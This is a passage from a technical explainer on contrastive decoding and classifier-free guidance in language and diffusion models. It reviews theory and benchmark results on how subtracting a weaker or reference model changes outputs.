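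The whole-text scores correlated closely with those probabilities (0.958), while the token-by-token scores barely correlated with them (0.090). The token-by-token product overrated completions such as "a great guy." and underrated "Carl Sagan." Words like "a" and "my" are likely after both prompts, so they score highly at the first step even if they lead to sentences that suit neither prompt.

Sequential Monte Carlo, the method in the paper's title, reduces the mismatch by generating many partial texts in parallel. It keeps a weight for each, and when the weights become too uneven, it copies partial texts with high weights and drops those with low ones. With enough partial texts, the result approaches the whole-text distribution. Chan and colleagues report that closer approximations can improve results, though they require running the models on many texts at once.

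That experiment multiplies two distributions without dividing by either. An experiment by Hamidieh and colleagues is closer to contrastive decoding. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3-0.6B, each for a different simple goal, such as readability or a varied vocabulary. They then combined several of these experts to predict what training on a mixture of the goals would produce. In three of their settings, the experts' weights add up to more than 1, so they subtract the starting model to compensate, as in the common formula.

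The table compares the two distributions in those settings. The last two columns give the distance from a model trained on the mixture, as a fraction of the starting model's distance, so lower is better.

| Experts combined | Equivalent α | Divergence between the two distributions | Change in reward with the whole-text version | Distance, token by token | Distance, whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
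| 2 | 0.29 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 1.48 | +0.02 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 2.72 | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The token-by-token and whole-text distributions differ noticeably over a 96-token response, but the average reward (in standardised units) hardly changes. The whole-text distribution is even further from the trained model than the token-by-token one. Hamidieh and colleagues made this comparison by reweighting 64 token-by-token responses to each of 16 prompts, without generating new text. With eight experts, the weights were so uneven that only about seven of each 64 responses effectively counted.

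*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) found something similar in work that combined a model's answers after several lines of reasoning. A whole-text correction mostly changed the wording of the answers rather than the model's performance on the task.

These results are compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding, since the probabilities of particular texts can change greatly while the average quality stays the same. However, the experts all started from the same small model. The sums at each step depend on how much the two models differ, so the mismatch could be larger when the reference is a much smaller model or one trained on toxic text.

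### Classifier-free guidance in language models

Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models at α = 0.5. The reference received only the last token of the prompt. The table shows accuracy without and with guidance.

| Test | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 73.6 → 81.3 | 79.1 → 84.0 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 66.3 → 75.4 | 95.1 → 96.6 |
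| ARC, easier part (science questions) | 52.5 → 58.9 | 79.7 → 84.2 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 73.0 → 76.9 | 84.1 → 86.3 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 73.1 → 71.8 | 84.8 → 83.0 |
| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 56.0 → 52.7 | 73.3 → 71.8 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 67.1 → 65.5 | 77.4 → 76.1 |

With guidance, LLaMA-7B scored higher on LAMBADA than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which had scored 77.9%. But guidance lowered scores on BoolQ and TriviaQA for all four LLaMA models, and on WinoGrande for every model tested. Sanchez and colleagues don't know why WinoGrande is an exception. The Bayesian reading doesn't explain it either, since the answer to a WinoGrande question depends on the sentence in the prompt.

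By one estimate, guidance helps about as much as doubling the number of parameters. Both roughly double the computation, so the main advantage of guidance is that it needs less memory.

When the model wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, low weights raised both accuracy and the share of answers in a valid format. At high weights, the format stayed valid but accuracy fell. One would expect this if the ratio acts as a classifier for the prompt, because a solution can look exactly like what the prompt asked for and still contain a wrong step.

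Guidance is standard in image generation, but *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that language models are rarely run with it. One reason may be that training can achieve the same effect, as it did in the system-prompt tests by Mu and colleagues. They suggest that guidance amplifies the model's existing mechanisms for obeying the system prompt.

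### Image models miss the target too

In image generation, the formula's nominal target is p(picture | description)^(1+α) / p(picture)^α. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) proves that diffusion models with guidance don't generally sample from this distribution. This is because guidance combines predictions for pictures that are still noisy, and adding noise to two distributions before combining them gives a different result from combining them first and then adding noise.

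Their simplest counterexample replaces pictures with single numbers. The numbers follow a Gaussian (bell curve) centered at zero, with variance 2 without the description and variance 1 with it. The table gives the variance after guidance, calculated from their formulas. DDPM and DDIM are two standard ways of removing noise. DDPM adds a little fresh noise at each step, while DDIM adds none. Without guidance, they produce the same distribution.

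| Weight | Nominal target | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| α = 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| α = 3 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| α = 7 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.008 |

Both methods give less varied results than the target, and DDIM's variance shrinks exponentially as the weight rises. (The paper's text says that DDPM's variance is about twice the target at high weights, but its formulas give about half.)

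Bradley and Nakkiran also show that, with very small steps, guided DDPM is equivalent to alternating between two operations. The first removes noise as if there were no guidance. The second nudges the image towards a sharpened distribution with twice the nominal α, but never runs long enough to reach it.

Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, argue that the distortion from guidance can disappear when the data have many dimensions, as pictures do. Early in generation, a noisy picture could still become a cat or a dog, and guidance pushes it towards the requested class. Once the picture clearly belongs to one class, the predictions with and without the label agree, so guidance has no further effect and the remaining steps produce an ordinary member of that class. In their simulations with two Gaussian classes, guidance distorted the results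 in 2 dimensions but hardly at all in 200. The proof requires classes that become clearly separated as dimensions are added, and the researchers accept that real image models lose variety under guidance.

In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain this loss with a different mathematical model. They assume that the pictures matching a description form several clusters, while the distribution without the description is a single broad cluster. They derive the exact distribution that guidance produces in this case. Guidance moves each cluster further from the overall average, which exaggerates its features. It also gives more weight to pictures close to the one the process would produce if the starting noise were zero.

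They tested the second effect on FLUX-Klein-9B, a recent image model, with prompts that produced two kinds of picture about equally often, such as a subject facing left or right. To predict which kind would become more common as the weight rose, they generated a picture from noise with its coarse structure removed. They did not use exactly zero noise because it often produced badly distorted pictures. The kind shown in the generated picture did become more common as the weight rose. Some variety remained even at α = 11, as their theory predicts, because the extra weighting never becomes narrower than one of the original clusters.

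### Which results apply to text?

The basic negative result also holds for text, but for a different reason. Both kinds of model apply the formula locally, and generally don't sample from the distribution that would result from applying it to the finished output. In language models, the error comes from rescaling the probabilities at every step, and Hamidieh and colleagues' relation describes it exactly.

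Diffusion models that write text have the same normalisation problem. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that rescaling one token's probabilities takes a sum over the vocabulary, but rescaling a whole sequence could require a sum over every possible sequence. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a sequence of ten, that sum has about 10^47 terms. The paper's method therefore guides each token separately.

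The variances in the table above don't apply to ordinary language models, which don't have Gaussian data or a choice between DDPM and DDIM. These models also have no starting noise to set to zero, so we can't use the theory of Pfrommer and colleagues to predict which texts would become more common at a high weight.

A plausible counterpart to the argument about many dimensions is that guidance should fade as the text gets longer if the reference is the same model without the prompt. After a few sentences about penguins, the model will probably predict more text about penguins even without the prompt, so removing the prompt makes less difference. Guidance wouldn't fade in this way with a smaller or toxic reference, which would keep differing from the base model however long the text becomes.

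Subtraction can make text less varied, and Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance made next-token predictions more certain, but the effect depends on the reference. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At α = 1, subtracting a reference that gives each token 0.5 raises the first token's probability to 0.99, while subtracting one that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 lowers it to 0.81. A reference that is more certain than the base model about the same token therefore makes the text more varied, which is how subtracting a repetitive small model can reduce repetition.

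## When does moving away from a weaker model bring a model closer to the truth?

Contrastive decoding would imitate a larger model if logits moved along a straight line as models grow, and it would reduce errors if the reference made the same errors as the base model, only larger. Both follow from simple algebra, but real models' logits often depart from the straight line. In image models, researchers measured the shared errors and found them too weak for subtraction to bring predictions closer to the truth, although it still improved the pictures.

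### Extrapolating to a larger model

If a small model gives a token a logit of 2 and a larger one from the same family gives it 4, a still larger model might give it 5 or 6. Chang and colleagues formalize this intuition in a theorem that assumes each token's logit is a linear function of the logarithm of model size.

Write x for the logarithm of a model's size and a + bx for a token's logit, where a and b can differ for every token. Subtraction then gives

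(1 + α)(a + b × x_base) − α(a + b × x_ref) = a + b × (x_base + α(x_base − x_ref))

The result lies on the same line, further along than the base model. How far along doesn't depend on a or b, so the logits of all tokens belong to one imaginary model of size

base size × (base size / reference size)^α

Chang and colleagues used Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters, so the base is about 99 times as large as the reference. The imaginary model has about 680 billion parameters at a reference temperature of T = 2 (α = 1) and about 32 billion at T = 4 (α = 1/3). As T falls towards 1, the size grows without limit, so the pure log-ratio corresponds to an infinitely large model. The theorem doesn't cover temperatures below 1, which the 2022 paper used for GPT-2.

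Logits can't keep changing linearly as models grow. If they did, the token whose logit rises fastest would eventually take all the probability, and a large enough model would be certain of every next word, even where a text could continue in many ways.

The theorem gives a reason for using a much smaller reference from the same family, since points further apart support a longer extrapolation. It also explains why the two models should have the same training data. If the reference favours mentioning Biden over Trump much more strongly than the base model does, subtracting it shifts probability towards Trump, even in a sentence about who was president from 2020 to 2024.

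### Checking the line against real models

If the assumption held, the imaginary model would give the same answers as a real model of its size. O'Brien and Lewis's GSM8K results, all obtained by subtracting the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, allow a rough check.

| Base model | α | Size of the imaginary model | Accuracy with subtraction | Real model of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.5 | 15 billion | 13.6% | LLaMA-13B: 17.0% |
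| LLaMA-7B | 1 | 33 billion | 11.0% | LLaMA-30B: 35.2% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.5 | 38 billion | 22.9% | LLaMA-30B: 35.2% |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.25 | 63 billion | 40.0% | LLaMA-65B: 51.0% |

In every case, subtraction performs well below the real model it is meant to imitate. For LLaMA-7B, doubling the subtraction weight should have imitated a much better model, but accuracy fell.

The theorem also implies that the choice of reference affects only how far the extrapolation goes. With LLaMA-65B as the base, subtracting the 1.5-billion-parameter model at α = 0.25 should imitate a 167-billion-parameter model, and subtracting the fully trained LLaMA-7B at α = 0.5 should imitate a 198-billion-parameter model. The results should be similar, but accuracy was 57.7% with the smaller reference and 49.9% with LLaMA-7B.

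Chang and colleagues checked one phrase, "President of the United States Joe Biden". At T = 1, contrastive decoding gave each correct next token a probability close to zero, because the small model could predict it too. At T = 2, the probabilities were still far from those of the real Pythia models.

### Obvious blindness

Contrastive decoding can reject an obvious answer that both models favor, a failure called "obvious blindness." In one example, the clues in a simple question point to bees, and both models give "Bees" the highest probability. The larger model also gives some probability to the rarer word "Invertebrates," while the small one gives it almost none. Subtraction then makes "Invertebrates" the top answer, which is partly wrong because many invertebrates can't fly.

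Made-up probabilities show how the line goes wrong:

| Answer | Base | Reference | Score at α = 1/3 | Score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Invertebrates | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.27 | 3.20 |

The stronger model gives "Invertebrates" 40 times the probability that the weaker model does. If its logit kept rising at this rate, "Invertebrates" would overtake "Bees" at α = 0.57. For the two Pythia models, this corresponds to a hypothetical model with about 96 billion parameters, but a real model of that size would probably still give "Bees" a higher probability. A plausibility threshold of 0.1 doesn't exclude "Invertebrates", because its probability in the stronger model is 0.08 and the cut-off is 0.06.

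This may be one reason the best weight depends on the task. Chang and colleagues suggest using a higher T, and therefore a lower α, where the straight line is inaccurate.

### Fitting a curve instead of a line

Their alternative, asymptotic probability decoding, uses models of several sizes and assumes that probabilities level off as models grow. For a token that becomes less likely with size, it fits the curve

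probability = limit + a × e^(−b(s − d))

where s is the logarithm of model size and a, b and d are positive. (The curve is flat for sizes below d.) For a token that becomes more likely, the method fits 1 minus the probability. The limit is the estimate for an infinitely large model. In the example, "Bees" can stay ahead because the method extrapolates both probabilities as curves that level off.

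Because running every model in the family for each word would be slow, Chang and colleagues fine-tune the smallest model so that subtracting it gives the limit directly. During training, a small neural network fits a curve through the real models' probabilities that approaches the proposed limit. If no such curve fits well, training adjusts the reference, which changes the limit. A penalty keeps the new reference close to the original. Without this penalty, the reference's logits tend to become zero, and the method returns the base model's predictions.

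The reference model was trained on 1.6% of Wikipedia. The finished method is as fast as contrastive decoding. The next table gives the Pythia models' perplexity on correct answers (lower is better).

| Test | 6.9B model | Contrastive decoding | Asymptotic probability decoding | 12B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 2.26 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 2.19 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.38 | 6.18 | 5.88 | 8.14 |
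| QASC, with relevant facts | 5.70 | 5.69 | 5.02 | 4.78 |
| QASC, question only | 8.13 | 7.74 | 7.77 | 7.61 |
| ARC | 4.43 | 4.38 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| SocialIQA | 8.44 | 7.60 | 7.38 | 7.90 |

The two QASC rows are the best evidence for obvious blindness. The new method clearly beats contrastive decoding only when the questions include the relevant facts, which make them easier.

The table also tests the straight line again. At T = 10, the imaginary model would have about 11.5 billion parameters, close to the real 12-billion-parameter one. Chang and colleagues tried that setting among others and reported the best result for each test, yet contrastive decoding did worse than the real model on four of the six. (The comparison is approximate because they selected the questions separately for the 12-billion-parameter model.)

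Results for other model families are mixed. With OPT-6.7B, contrastive decoding had lower perplexity than the new method on CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA, but higher perplexity on the other four tests. With Qwen1.5-4B, contrastive decoding raised perplexity on all six tests, while the new method lowered it on four. A trend with size can also reverse, since OPT-13B had higher perplexity than OPT-6.7B on five of the six tests.

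The new method also made longer texts more factual by one measure. When OPT continued sentences from Wikipedia, the share of names that didn't appear in the relevant articles fell from 38.2% with contrastive decoding to 34.1%, at similar diversity. For Pythia it fell only from 42.2% to 41.1%. Severe repetition became more common for both models, rising from 0.8% to 3.4% of OPT's continuations. Human raters scored the factuality of 150 continuations at 2.07 out of 5, compared with 2.00 for contrastive decoding, a difference too small to mean much.

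Fitting the same kind of curve to logits instead of probabilities gave less factual text. This is further, though indirect, evidence against extrapolating logits.

### Subtracting shared errors

*In-situ Autoguidance* states a different premise, from Karras and colleagues, that a weaker model trained on the same task makes errors that are broadly similar to a stronger model's but larger. *EpiCoDe* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) analyses what this would mean for language models by treating each logit as an ideal model's logit plus a random error that averages zero.

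Let the base model's typical error be 1 (measured as a standard deviation) and the reference's be k, which is greater than 1. After subtraction, the remaining error is

(1 + α) × base error − α × reference error

The paper works out two extreme cases. If the reference's error is always exactly k times the base model's, the typical error becomes 1 − α(k − 1), which the paper calls a variance but is a standard deviation. If the two errors are independent, the variance becomes (1 + α)² + α²k², so subtraction always makes the logits worse.

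The cases in between follow from the standard formula for the variance of a difference. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, then

error variance = (1 + α)² + α²k² − 2ρα(1 + α)k

At α = 0 this equals 1, and its slope there is 2(1 − ρk), so a small contrast weight reduces the error only if ρ is greater than 1/k. Where the base model's logit is too high by 1, the reference's is too high by ρk on average. For subtraction to help, the reference therefore has to exaggerate the base model's errors, and being less accurate overall isn't enough.

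The table gives the typical error after subtraction for k = 2, where the correlation has to exceed 0.5.

| α | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.09 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.84 | 3.61 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.97 | 5.29 | 7.21 |

Even with perfect correlation, too large a weight overshoots. The error is zero at α = 1, but at α = 2 it is as large as it was without subtraction, in the opposite direction. At ρ = 0.9, the best weight is about 0.57, which removes only a quarter of the error, and weights above about 1.14 increase the error above its original size.

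However, subtraction can improve an answer without making the logits more accurate. Suppose the right token's logit should be 1 higher than a wrong token's but is 1 lower. If subtraction makes it 5 higher, the error in the margin doubles from 2 to 4, but greedy decoding now picks the right token. Chen and colleagues use CONCOR to measure whether subtraction favours the right token, which is what matters in a choice between two. Sampling is more sensitive to overshooting because it draws tokens according to their probabilities.

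### The EpiCoDe experiments

Tao, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on Chinese questions about law, mathematics and logic, making two passes through each dataset. For plain contrastive decoding, they subtracted a checkpoint saved after the first pass from the finished model.

EpiCoDe adds a step before the subtraction, moving the fine-tuned model's weights slightly further in the direction they changed between the two checkpoints. This extrapolated model becomes the base model, and the fine-tuned model becomes the reference. Both kinds of subtraction use a plausibility threshold of 0.1.

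The table shows accuracy on mathematics, averaged over ten training runs.

| Model | Fine-tuned | Extrapolated weights only | Plain contrastive decoding | EpiCoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 27.3 | 27.1 | 26.9 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 39.5 | 40.8 | 39.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 57.1 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 58.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.5 | 49.7 | 53.1 | 54.3 |

Plain contrastive decoding slightly lowered average accuracy for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen2-1.5B, and improved each in only four of ten runs. On law and logic, it raised average accuracy for all four models, by 0.5 to 3.2 points. EpiCoDe beat the fine-tuned model in 117 of 120 runs. Tao and colleagues chose the weights on separate validation data, so tuning on the test questions can't explain these gains.

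The choice of reference mattered. Subtracting the first-pass checkpoint from the extrapolated model often left accuracy about the same. Subtracting the original chat model often made the result worse than ordinary fine-tuning, especially in mathematics.

They also subtracted a fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B from the extrapolated Qwen2-7B. Compared with the fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, accuracy rose by 0.6 points on law and 1.2 on logic but fell by 7.7 on mathematics. In two of the mathematics runs, accuracy dropped from about 57% to about 16%. If the average covers ten runs, as in the main tests, these two runs account for the entire loss on mathematics.

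Tao and colleagues take these results as evidence that models with similar weights make similar errors, but they didn't measure the errors or their correlation. The theory also doesn't easily explain the size of the gains. On the logic test, the best extrapolation step was less than 1% of the distance between the two checkpoints for all four models. The errors of models this similar probably have a correlation close to 1, but then k should be close to 1 too. With k = 1.01, subtracting even a perfectly correlated reference removes only 1% of the error at α = 1, yet the subtraction raised Llama's accuracy on logic from 55.1% to 57.5%.

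### Image models improve without meeting the condition

Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026) measured the errors that diffusion models share in *Guidance as Variance Matching*. They subtracted the predictions of a small image model, EDM2-XS, from those of the larger EDM2-S, and used the much larger EDM2-XL as a stand-in for the ideal prediction.

On average, the small model repeated only about 0.6 of the larger model's error. Subtraction can make predictions more accurate only if this figure, ρk in the formula above, exceeds 1. The most accurate combination had α = −0.25, which means adding some of the small model's prediction instead of subtracting it.

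Yet subtraction improved the pictures. Their quality, measured by FID, was best at α = 0.7, where the squared distance from the ideal prediction was 2.1 to 2.5 times that of EDM2-S alone. EDM2-XL is an imperfect stand-in, but its errors should make the shared part look larger than it is. When Backour and colleagues used the average of three models instead, the figure fell to between 0.29 and 0.54. The one exception they found was a reference from the same training run as the base model, with its weights averaged over a longer period.

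These results are consistent with the repair experiments by Karras and colleagues, who deliberately gave both models the same kind of damage. The matching damage may well have created large enough shared errors. But shared errors can't be the general explanation for why subtraction improves undamaged image models.

Backour and colleagues propose that subtraction restores missing variety. A diffusion model learns to predict the average of all the clean pictures that a noisy picture could have come from, and these averages vary less than real pictures. Subtraction amplifies the differences between two models' predictions, so the combined predictions vary more. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, their variance matches that of real data when α is 6.44, close to the published setting of 6.5. Across eleven models, the calculated and published settings had a rank correlation of 0.96.

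Their theory also predicts that subtraction can sometimes work in both directions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CommonCanvas, which were trained on different pictures, each improved when the researchers subtracted the other. Error correction can't explain this, because it would require both ρk and ρ/k to exceed 1, and no correlation ρ is high enough for that. However, for some pairs, subtraction improves only one of the models, and the researchers don't know why.

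This explanation doesn't carry over directly to ordinary language models. They predict a probability for every possible token instead of an average, so sampling from ideal predictions would already give the right amount of variety. Researchers could still make the measurement on text by using a much larger model's logits as the stand-in.

The closest evidence from language models comes from audio tests by Lin and colleagues, in which subtraction corrected more errors of the types whose first token was also likely under the reference model. This is consistent with the idea that the model and its reference share errors, but the finding covers only the first token of wrong answers.

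Without such measurements, the error model explains earlier results too easily, because one can attribute any reference's failure to errors that were too different (a low ρ) or too small (a low k). For example, later checkpoints failed as references for the diffusion language models of Dilip and colleagues. A low k could be the reason, but nobody predicted the failure from measured errors.

### References that get different information

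Neither theory covers references made with a misleading prompt or a damaged image. The extrapolation theorem requires a scale on which moving from the reference to the base model, and then further, leads towards the truth. Chang and colleagues suggest that the amount of toxic or false training data could replace model size as that scale. But on a scale of image noise, a model given an undamaged image is already at zero, and there is no real model below zero for the subtraction to approximate. A change of prompt doesn't obviously lie on any scale.

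The error model assumes that errors average zero, but a damaged input can push every answer in the same direction. If the base model has no such bias and the reference's logits favour "no" by m on average, subtracting the reference shifts every answer toward "yes" by αm. This matches *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, where subtracting a noisy picture pushed the model toward "yes" about equally whether "yes" was right or wrong.

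For references made by withholding a document, *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware (2026)* calculates when the model's preference between two tokens reverses. If L_with and L_without are the right token's leads over a wrong one with and without the document, its lead after subtraction is

(1 + α) × L_with − α × L_without

The preference reverses where this lead is zero, as at α = 0.77 in the made-up Dumbledore example.

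The formula also amplifies the effect of a document that misleads the model. Suppose the right answer leads by 1 without the document and trails by 1 with it. At α = 1, it trails by 3, and larger weights widen the gap. Averaging the two runs would produce a tie, so correcting the error would require giving more weight to the run without the document. That weighting would also reduce the influence of a correct document, so choosing the weight requires knowing whether the document is right.
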